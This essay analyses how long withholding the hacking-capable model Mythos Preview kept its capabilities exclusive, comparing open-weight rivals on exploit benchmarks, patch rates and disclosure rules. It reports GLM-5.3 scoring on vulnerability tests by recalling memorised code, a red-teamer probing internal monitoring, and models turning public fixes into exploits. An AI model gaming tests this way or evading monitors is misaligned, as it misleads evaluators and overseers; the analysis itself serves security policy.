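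Ten days after GLM-5.2's release, Tom Uren had argued in Lawfare that governments could not keep dangerous models away from bad actors and should prepare for everyone to have something like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Judging by CAISI's figures, this was premature as a description of June, when the best downloadable model was far behind, but it was more accurate as a forecast.

The next candidate was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench. It never reached the last stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the benchmark's 41 flaws. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.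 Only closed models had completed the whole attack before Kimi K3 did so in one of its ten attempts.

Open-weight models have also trailed closed ones in general ability, by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index. But all such figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the website LessWrong, found that the general gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for public tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern in programming. The model scored 75.3 per cent to Mythos Preview's 89.6 on a well-known public test, but 41.7 to 80.1 on a test that CAISI had written and kept private.

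### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model capable enough at finding and exploiting flaws to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. Selected security partners could use the model during that time. Z.ai had said from the start that it would publish the weights, and it admitted that it could not control what people did with them afterwards.

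*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the company released GLM-5.3's weights. The public had known about Mythos Preview for roughly twenty weeks by then, so if GLM-5.3 was as good, the exclusive period lasted about that long.

Z.ai's own figures were mixed. It reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8. In this benchmark, a model receives descriptions of 1,507 old vulnerabilities and must make the affected programs crash, so the difference is about eleven vulnerabilities. Epoch AI suspects that the best models already score about as high as the benchmark's flawed questions allow, in which case such a small lead means very little.

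ExploitBench separates the models more widely. Its 41 vulnerabilities are all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and a model earns credit for each of 16 increasingly serious things its exploit can do.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | CAISI |
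| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | 78.0% | Z.ai |

Testers run the benchmark in slightly different ways, so scores from different rows are only roughly comparable. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are about 3 points apart, which is too close to rank them, since the two results for GLM-5.2 also differ by 3 points. Mythos 5 scored well above both. GLM-5.3 had apparently caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, but not with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

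CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. CAISI estimated that the model trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3.

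Anthropic agreed that its lead had ended. Its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that Glasswing had given defenders a head start before malicious actors had similar models, and that "those models have now arrived". They also compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports the main result, that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56.

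The difference is 1.5 percentage points. If every attempt were independent, its standard error would be:

√(2 × 0.129 × 0.871 ÷ 410) ≈ 0.023

That is 2.3 percentage points, so chance could easily produce such a gap. The real uncertainty is larger, because the models made many attempts at the same 41 flaws. Both success rates are far below the 20 flaws out of 41 that UK AISI and CAISI reported for the best closed models. Anthropic must have used a stricter test, a different set-up or weaker models, so its figures are useful mainly for comparing the two models.

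In a second test, Anthropic asked models to take control of a running program. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 100 tasks and GLM-5.3 in 4. With so few successes, the difference could easily be luck. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that Kimi K3 and a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, scored zero.

Anthropic also had human researchers work with GLM-5.3. In one session, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version of the model built an exploit from two flaws that were already public. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The sessions show that the model is useful for more than benchmarks, but without comparable sessions using Mythos Preview,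 they can't show which model is better.

Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic sells closed models, is considering a stock market listing and wants more regulation. Anthropic therefore had a reason to make an open-weight competitor look dangerous. But a company would not normally want to tell customers that a model they can download nearly equals one it keeps for selected partners. CAISI's four-month estimate fits Anthropic's account, and CAISI sells neither model.

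### Evidence against parity

Writing an exploit for a known flaw is one part of an attack. The security company Irregular tested models on longer operations, in which a model must choose its own route through a simulated network and recover from failures. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

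GLM-5.3 was probably also worse than Mythos Preview at long attacks. In Irregular's tests, it failed every run in 10 of the benchmark's 13 scenarios, so it completed at most 3 ÷ 13, or 23 per cent, of its runs (assuming equal numbers of runs per scenario). Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview as completing 29.2 per cent of its runs on the same benchmark, and Mythos 5 as completing 36.7 per cent. This comparison assumes that Irregular had not made the scenarios harder in the meantime.

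Irregular also checked how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code memorised in training. A model that has memorised the original program can spot a planted change without being very good at finding flaws. But Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so this is a reason to distrust all models' scores on such tests and does not clearly favour open or closed models.

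GLM-5.3 also came surprisingly early, in August 2026. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, other closed models should have reached its level around November 2026, and open-weight models, which lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, between March and June 2027. Perhaps Z.ai made unusually fast progress, or GLM-5.3 is less capable than its scores suggest. The seven-month estimate could also be too high, since its interval started at three months.

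The evidence suggests that the exclusive period depended on the task. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at turning a known flaw into an exploit, and its weights were released about twenty weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. No open-weight model had clearly matched Mythos Preview at long attacks on whole networks by the end of October, more than six months after the announcement.

An attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 also has to buy or rent expensive computers to run it well, because it has 320 billion weights. Testers found that the safeguards of GLM-5.3 and other recent open-weight models often failed to keep the models from helping with attacks, so safeguards will not reliably stop such an attacker.

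### How rivals catch up

A rival can match a withheld model by developing its own, by training a model to imitate the original's answers, or by stealing the weights. Which of these happened matters to a developer deciding what to protect, because better security around the weights guards only against theft.

Z.ai says it developed GLM-5.3's abilities itself, and My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports the company's explanation. Developers usually train a base model on an enormous amount of text and code, then train it further on particular kinds of task, a stage called post-training. Z.ai says it kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and greatly expanded post-training, with more tasks, more varied practice environments and more computing power. The expanded training included cybersecurity exercises. By Z.ai's figures, the score on the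 ExploitBench benchmark rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent within two months, and the number of flaws the model could exploit in six hours on another benchmark, ExploitGym, rose from 39 to 130.

Z.ai said that its model's hacking skills had improved faster than it expected. If that is true, other developers with a good base model may be able to make the same improvement quickly. In June, Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios he doubted that China could build competitive models without the most advanced chips and vast amounts of data. Z.ai's gains weaken that argument, because shortages of chips and data may well hold back new base models, but Z.ai apparently improved a great deal without making one.

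Nobody outside Z.ai has published evidence confirming this account of the training. Anyone can use the released weights to check what the model can do, but the weights do not record where the practice material came from, so it is hard to tell from them whether some of it was answers from a competitor's model.

AI developers are often accused of distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. It based the accusation on its own account records, which outsiders have not been able to examine in full. The accusation did not include Z.ai and came before Mythos Preview, so it cannot explain how anyone matched that model.

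The dates limit how much imitation could have contributed. Few people had access to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was available for three days before the June directive, and GLM-5.2 came out four days after that, which left almost no time to collect answers and train on them. GLM-5.3 came two months later, so Z.ai could in principle have used answers from several strong American models, though this is unproven. Answers from a model that refuses many hacking requests would also have been less useful for teaching hacking skills.

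There is no public evidence that anyone stole the weights of Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, though a careful thief might leave no trace. The intruders of 7 April reportedly had access to the model through a vendor, not to its weights. The results can also be explained without a theft. GLM-5.3 improved on a model that Z.ai had already released, and it still scored well below Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. A company that had secretly obtained the Mythos 5 weights could presumably have done better.

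OpenAI is the clearest case of independent development. It had its own staff, chips and earlier models, and it released GPT-5.5 within weeks of the Mythos announcement, too soon for the announcement to have prompted the work. The several groups that rebuilt GPT-2, by contrast, had OpenAI's paper to follow. By 2026 the largest developers published much less about their methods, but they were already working on similar problems, and keeping its method secret gave Anthropic little extra time over a competitor that had nearly finished.

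## What did the head start from withholding achieve?

By about the end of August 2026, roughly twenty weeks after Anthropic's announcement, anyone could download a model that wrote exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Even a short delay can be worthwhile if defenders use it to make their computers harder to attack. Somebody has to find each flaw, write a fix, and install it on the machines that run the software. Attackers can keep using a flaw until the fix is installed, so finding it protects nobody by itself.

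### Project Glasswing's results

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said it had already used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It then gave the model to about 50 Glasswing partners that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

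The figure of 10,000 counts flaws that the partners found. Anthropic gave no total for how many they had fixed, and it withheld most of the details because attackers could have used them against people who had not yet updated. This precaution is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to trust the company. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, saying there was "something fishy about the data".

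Anthropic has published more about its own scans of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. It keeps a public dashboard of the results (Anthropic, 2026), and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records what the dashboard showed in May.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
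| Confirmed by human reviewers | 1,587 (only those the model rated serious) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of the November reports to maintainers without an outside review, so the rows are not a simple sequence. The November column also includes flaws found by other Claude models. Reviewers had examined only about a sixth of the possible flaws by November, although 94 per cent of those they examined were real.

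By November, maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. In May, Anthropic had said the number of fixes was low partly because it was early, as maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Those 90 days had since passed for the first reports. Even if all 629 fixes had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those flaws would still have been unfixed. Anthropic also said that it probably missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them, and that many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

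In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) checked the dashboard against Anthropic's list of individual findings about five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 fixes, but the list showed only 202. Anthropic had updated the list in bulk just twice, which may explain some of the gap. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. In 18 cases, somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities, but his comparison used Anthropic's published records.

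### How many flaws remain after a delay?

The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose that they know about every flaw on the first day and that it takes *H* months to fix half of whatever remains. The share left after *t* months is:

Share left = 2^(−t/H)

If half of the remaining flaws are fixed every two months, about 18 per cent are left after five months. If fixing half takes six months, about 56 per cent are left at that point. A flaw counts as fixed only when users have installed the fix. Both figures assume that the pace stays constant, that every flaw is equally likely to be fixed next, and that programmers add no new ones.

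Anthropic's dashboard allows a rough estimate of *H* for open-source software. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reported flaws awaiting a fix rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. If it rose steadily, the backlog averaged about 2,980. Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in those 5.4 months, or about 3.3 per cent of the average backlog each month. At that rate, they would take about 21 months to fix half.

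| Time to fix half of what remains | Left after 5 months | Left after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 18% | 3% |
| 6 months | 56% | 31% |
| 21 months | 85% | 72% |

The estimate of 21 months is probably too pessimistic about fixes, because Anthropic misses some of them and some of the unreviewed reports must be false alarms or trivial bugs that nobody will fix. But the estimate also leaves out the time users take to install a fix. Mozilla was clearly much faster, so an average over all software would hide a large difference between well-funded companies and volunteers.

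Fixing most of the flaws may still not keep attackers out, because one remaining flaw can be enough. If a product begins with 20 serious flaws and each independently has an 18 per cent chance of surviving the delay, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one survives. Having fewer flaws makes an attacker's search longer and more expensive, and many attacks need several flaws together. Even so, a programme that removes four-fifths of the flaws will usually prevent a smaller share of the attacks.

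### Fixes that reveal flaws

Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. A project like Glasswing therefore gives attackers thousands of clues, each useful until people install the update.

Working out an attack from a fix used to require a scarce specialist and a lot of time. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities. Even WannaCry, which used a stolen exploit, came two months after Microsoft's fix.

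Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave Mythos Preview 18 security fixes for Firefox and 21 for the core of Windows. It built working exploits for eight of each. The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, while the fixes in the test had typically taken 19 days to get from Mozilla's public code into a released version. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each, although Microsoft does not publish the source code. With safeguards off, the best of Anthropic's public models exploited only two of the Firefox flaws and none of the Windows ones.

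These attacks were incomplete. The Firefox tests used one component outside the full browser, and the Windows exploits would have helped only someone who already had limited access to the machine. Still, the results suggest that withholding had a benefit beyond the number of flaws fixed. While few people had a model this good, users had more time to install each fix before an attacker could exploit the flaw it revealed.

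By October, a downloadable model could attack the whole browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), an Epoch AI experiment, used GLM-5.3 to compromise all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each version came out, but for the most recent versions it also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. They reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

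Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preparation and early tests. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser and failed. An attacker who paid for the preparation once could reuse it on later versions, so $1,000 is the better guide to the cost of continuing. Ament and colleagues did not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

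Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. GLM-5.3 had at most 48 hours for each Firefox version and once needed only 12, so even a weekly schedule can leave users exposed for several days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. This is easier for a company that controls its own updates than for one whose software thousands of other organisations have to install themselves.

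### "Black October"

In late October 2026, so many serious flaws and break-ins became public within a few days that people in the security industry started calling the month "Black October". The most alarming news concerned PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites whose language outsiders can identify. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* reports that several security researchers, all using AI, had developed a way to attack PHP in the previous few months. The NSA told website owners to install the 21 October fixes immediately or go offline until they could.

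Vaishnavi Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that one group of researchers used OpenAI's models and another, at Google's security company Wiz, used its own. People had raised the possibility of such an attack in 2004, but nobody had made one work. Details leaked before the fix was ready, and the first fix did not cover older versions of PHP. According to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026), Cloudflare saw thousands of users trying to exploit the flaws ten hours before the official announcement and later counted millions of attempts. Project Glasswing had been running for six months by then, and neither account credits it with finding the flaws.

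Some of the month's news reflected defenders' work. Microsoft issued its largest update ever, covering more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude. Disclosures had roughly doubled during the year, but Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) cautions that successful attacks have not necessarily risen at the same rate. When defenders find and fix old flaws, disclosures rise even if nobody is attacking.

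Reuters collected more direct evidence on attacks by surveying 16 companies that respond to break-ins, sell technology or provide insurance. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) carried the results on 30 November. Most of the companies reported large increases in October.

| Company | Change in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
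| Sygnia | Tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, but severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Flat | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

Companies that sell protection have a reason to emphasise danger, and they did not all count the same thing. Some of the survey's other figures were for requests for help, which can rise faster than break-ins. The number of victims Sygnia turned away on 29 October matched its total for January to June, and those victims presumably called other firms. Still, so many separate reports of an increase are hard to dismiss. Attacks probably did rise in October, although the two flat results and Rapid7's level count of severe incidents suggest that the rise was uneven and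 perhaps mostly in less serious attacks.

There is less evidence about losses, and the survey gave no total. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, but one theft is little evidence of a trend, and cryptocurrency companies were frequent victims long before these models existed.

The cause of the increase is also uncertain. Reuters had reported on 19 October that a criminal used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and Microsoft described another automated campaign two days later. Experts told Reuters that freely available tools for running AI agents had made hackers much more effective. But Rapid7 saw a "year-long climb", which must have begun before anyone could download GLM-5.3. The attacks on PHP followed a leak, and attackers who had read the leaked details may not have needed a very good model.

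### Would an open Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

Attacks increased within two months of GLM-5.3's release, which seems to support Anthropic's decision to withhold its model. The company had argued in May that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such a model, and that releasing one without them would make it much cheaper for almost anyone to attack flawed software. It expected other developers to catch up soon and wanted the organisations responsible for the most important software to have a head start.

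The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought that people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", were exaggerating the danger. A little over a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert wrote that the model had reached Mythos Preview's level and that little seemed to have changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a completely new level of risk.

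His argument compares two different situations. GLM-5.3 arrived after Mozilla, Cloudflare and others had spent months looking for flaws with Mythos Preview, while an open release of Mythos in April would have reached attackers and defenders on the same day. A quiet September could therefore mean that the model was never very dangerous, or that the delay had worked. A month was also a short time for criminals to change their methods.

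Lambert (2026) partly revised his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October. He still largely stood by his original claim but was nervous about it, and he no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He gave more credit to people who had warned of a period of instability without predicting catastrophe. He also pointed out that a criminal using the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit a particular website.

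*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 in August by warning that open-weight models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has a commercial interest in that warning, because it sells access to closed models and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the October figures are consistent with his prediction.

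Joshua Saxe gave a similar warning in June in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, but drew a different conclusion about Mythos. A criminal who uses a closed model leaves records with its developer that can later expose their methods and targets, while one who runs GLM-5.2 on private machines leaves none. Saxe therefore thought it was a mistake to keep Mythos, which Anthropic could monitor, from most defenders while attackers could download a nearly comparable model. He wanted defenders to get the best models quickly, even if some attackers got access too.

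A similar argument supports releasing GLM-5.3. Small companies and volunteers outside Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview to check their software. An article reposted by traeai describes GLM-5.3 as a potentially cheaper way to look for flaws, and Z.ai launched a scanning service called OpenVuln alongside it. But criminals can use the same weights, and they do not have to wait for anyone to approve a fix.

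One of Anthropic's figures supports giving more defenders access. In the three weeks after the company launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed through Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to customers fixing their own code, while volunteers had to deal with reports from an outsider. The flaws may have differed in severity, so the totals are not a fair test of the models, but they suggest that many organisations could have started fixing vulnerabilities without Mythos.

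However, access to a better bug-finder might have made little difference to open-source volunteers. They already had more reports than they could handle, and needed people, money or reliable help with writing fixes. Anthropic was giving this some attention through a partnership with a foundation that helps maintainers sort reports. But in October the company's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, warned that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure.

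### What would count as evidence for the delay?

Glasswing gave selected defenders a powerful model and kept it from everyone else. The thousands of flaws that partners found are evidence about the effect of giving defenders access, since the partners could have found them even if Anthropic had published the weights on the same day. Withholding the model can be credited only with preventing attacks that would have happened if more people had had it, and nobody can count those directly.

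Researchers could partly measure what the delay achieved by running GLM-5.3 on the versions of important programs that people were using in April 2026, recording which flaws it could find and exploit, and checking how many of those flaws users had removed by the end of August. If the share was large, the delay prevented many of the attacks that GLM-5.3 would otherwise have made possible. If it was small, defenders had mostly fixed flaws that the new attackers would not have found, or had not installed the fixes in time. The researchers would also have to exclude flaws that defenders would have fixed without Mythos Preview.

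A second approach would compare organisations whose software Glasswing covered with similar ones it did not, before and after GLM-5.3's release:

Estimated effect = (after − before) for covered organisations − (after − before) for the others

To take invented numbers, suppose that monthly break-ins rose from 100 to 130 in the covered group and from 100 to 170 in the other. The estimated effect would be 40 fewer break-ins a month for the covered group. However, Anthropic chose large organisations as Glasswing's partners, and these probably had better security already. The comparison would need to match them with others that had been facing similar attacks and defending themselves about as well.

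It would also have to account for attackers who change targets. If 20 of the break-ins in the second group would otherwise have happened in the first, both groups would have had 150 without Glasswing. The formula would still give a reduction of 40, although the total had not fallen.

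## Should a developer say what it is withholding?

A developer that withholds a model must also decide how much to say about it. It can tell nobody outside the company, tell only the government, or announce what the model can do, with or without results from outside testers. Anthropic, for example, could have asked its Glasswing partners to keep quiet about Mythos Preview, or kept the model for its own staff and told nobody else.

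| Choice | Who gets a warning | What rivals learn | Who can check the claim | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | Only the company's staff | Nothing, unless it leaks | Nobody outside | Rises with time and the number of staff who know |
| Tell only the government | Officials, and anyone they choose to warn | Nothing directly | Government testers | Higher, because officials and lawmakers know too |
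| Announce the capability | Everyone | That it is possible, and for which tasks | Nobody without access to the model | Existence is public; method and weights can still leak |
| Announce it with outside results | Everyone, with an idea of how serious it is | Also roughly how good the model is | The testers, and readers who trust them | The same, plus anything the testers might expose |

A public warning is more useful for a hacking capability than for most weapons. Green and Long expect states to reveal what their rivals can't easily counter, but a developer that wants software repaired hopes its announcement will prompt countermeasures. A company that hears a model can write exploits may install fixes faster, even if it doesn't know which flaws the model found.

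The drawback of announcing a withheld capability is that competitors learn it is possible, which matters little if they nearly have it already. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. OpenAI therefore probably learned little from Anthropic's announcement. The source also disclosed the existence of OpenAI's model before OpenAI had announced it.

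If a developer tells only the government, officials decide who else gets a warning. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for testing the most advanced models for up to a month before release. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) notes that the order recommends cooperation but does not require it. The NSA has a leading part in the testing. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported in August that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, so the public could not tell which developers had chosen this option. Five Democratic senators asked in a letter how the administration was judging a model's risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

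The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so when a developer's model finds a software flaw, the agency may prefer to keep it secret for its own use instead of warning the software's users.

### Models that stay inside the company

Nobody can count the models that companies have kept entirely secret. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) instead asked researchers what they expected companies to do. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 people, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, about AI systems that could meaningfully contribute to AI research. Of the twenty who clearly addressed whether companies would release such systems, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers. "Internal" generally meant withheld from the public,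 so it could include systems shared with government agencies as well as those kept entirely secret.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a model would help competitors. Limited computing power came up in 10 interviews, since a company that serves customers has less left for its own research. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. Security came up in six interviews, including the risk that a competitor would train its own model on the released model's answers.

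Participants also gave reasons to doubt that companies would keep capabilities secret. Money came up in ten interviews. A startup founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because AI companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and need to show investors growing revenue. The government came up in seven interviews, because it might demand access or force a company to be more open. In three, participants expected that companies could not keep such an advantage even if they tried, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and others make the same discoveries. Participants also mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

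These numbers are a rough guide to opinion in a small group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. Many participants worked for the companies whose behaviour they were predicting, which may have made them better informed or more loyal.

Some participants expected companies to sell weaker versions of their models and keep the full ones for themselves. Anthropic did something close to this in June, when it sold Fable 5 to the public and restricted Mythos 5. But even if a company later announces a model, usually only its staff know about it at first. Anthropic's employees used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development.

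Such periods may be hard to extend. At the lowest leak rate in Grimes's model, a company with 2,000 insiders (an assumed number) would have less than a 1 per cent chance of exposure in a year. Yet Mythos and OpenAI's similar model became known within two weeks of each other, both before their developers had announced them. Grimes took that rate from an American surveillance programme whose staff could go to prison for leaking, and AI companies have much weaker ways to punish leakers.

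### What developers should report

A company can announce a capability without publishing everything about it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recommend that developers publicly describe the models they use internally in general terms and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted testers. They count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for tasks such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining its core systems, even if customers can use it too.

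| Subject | For the public | For regulators or trusted testers |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models exceed public ones in areas such as hacking | Detailed figures for the computing power that internal models use |
| Usage | The kinds of task the models do | Where they work in the training process, and how independently |
| Safety measures | A general account of monitoring and training | Details of the monitoring systems that could help someone evade them |
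| Governance | How staff can raise concerns | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

Charnock and colleagues accept that a company may not answer everything at once, and they prioritise four disclosures. One is how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones, which is the main thing outsiders need to know about a withheld hacking model. The others are the company's safety measures, the worrying behaviour it watches for and how it would respond, and how much of the work on its training systems a human expert reviews. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly.

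If a company discloses that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors may hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues recommend rounded figures or confidential reports in such cases.

The harder problem is that a developer could understate what its models can do, and outsiders without access could not tell. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little reason to mislead, because a written report can be used against them later. That risk deters a developer only if somebody eventually learns the truth. Outside access is a better safeguard, and some developers have allowed it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. A METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several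 new weaknesses.

Some of this reporting is compulsory. California's SB 53 was in force in December 2026, and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues describe the parts that concern internal use.

| Rules | What developers must publish | What they must report to officials |
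|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | Quarterly summaries of internal-use risks; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A similar framework | Confidential quarterly summaries of internal-use risks |
| EU code of practice | No set list of facts about internal models | Model reports that describe past and expected use, including in developing other models; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |

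These rules make it harder for a large developer to tell nobody, but they mostly lead it to the second choice, telling only officials. Neither the California law nor the European code specifies which facts about an internal model the public should be told. A developer could probably publish its general framework, file its confidential summaries and still never tell the public that it had a model like Mythos.

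### Mythos and the classified systems

The American government's use of Mythos became public through unnamed sources and a senator. In February 2026 the Defense Department moved to cut off Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with the company. On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was nevertheless discussing the use of Mythos Preview inside the government. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was already using it. Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) said that Reuters could not immediately verify this.

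On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. Warner, who was arguing for compulsory testing of advanced models before release, said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. According to the hearing notice, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the hearing was open to the public and its four witnesses came from a trade association and three research organisations, so no NSA witness was there to confirm or correct him.

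*The Economist* quoted the remark, and Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traces how social media users turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said the quotation shouldn't be taken literally, since the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under particular conditions. He regretted leaving out that caveat.

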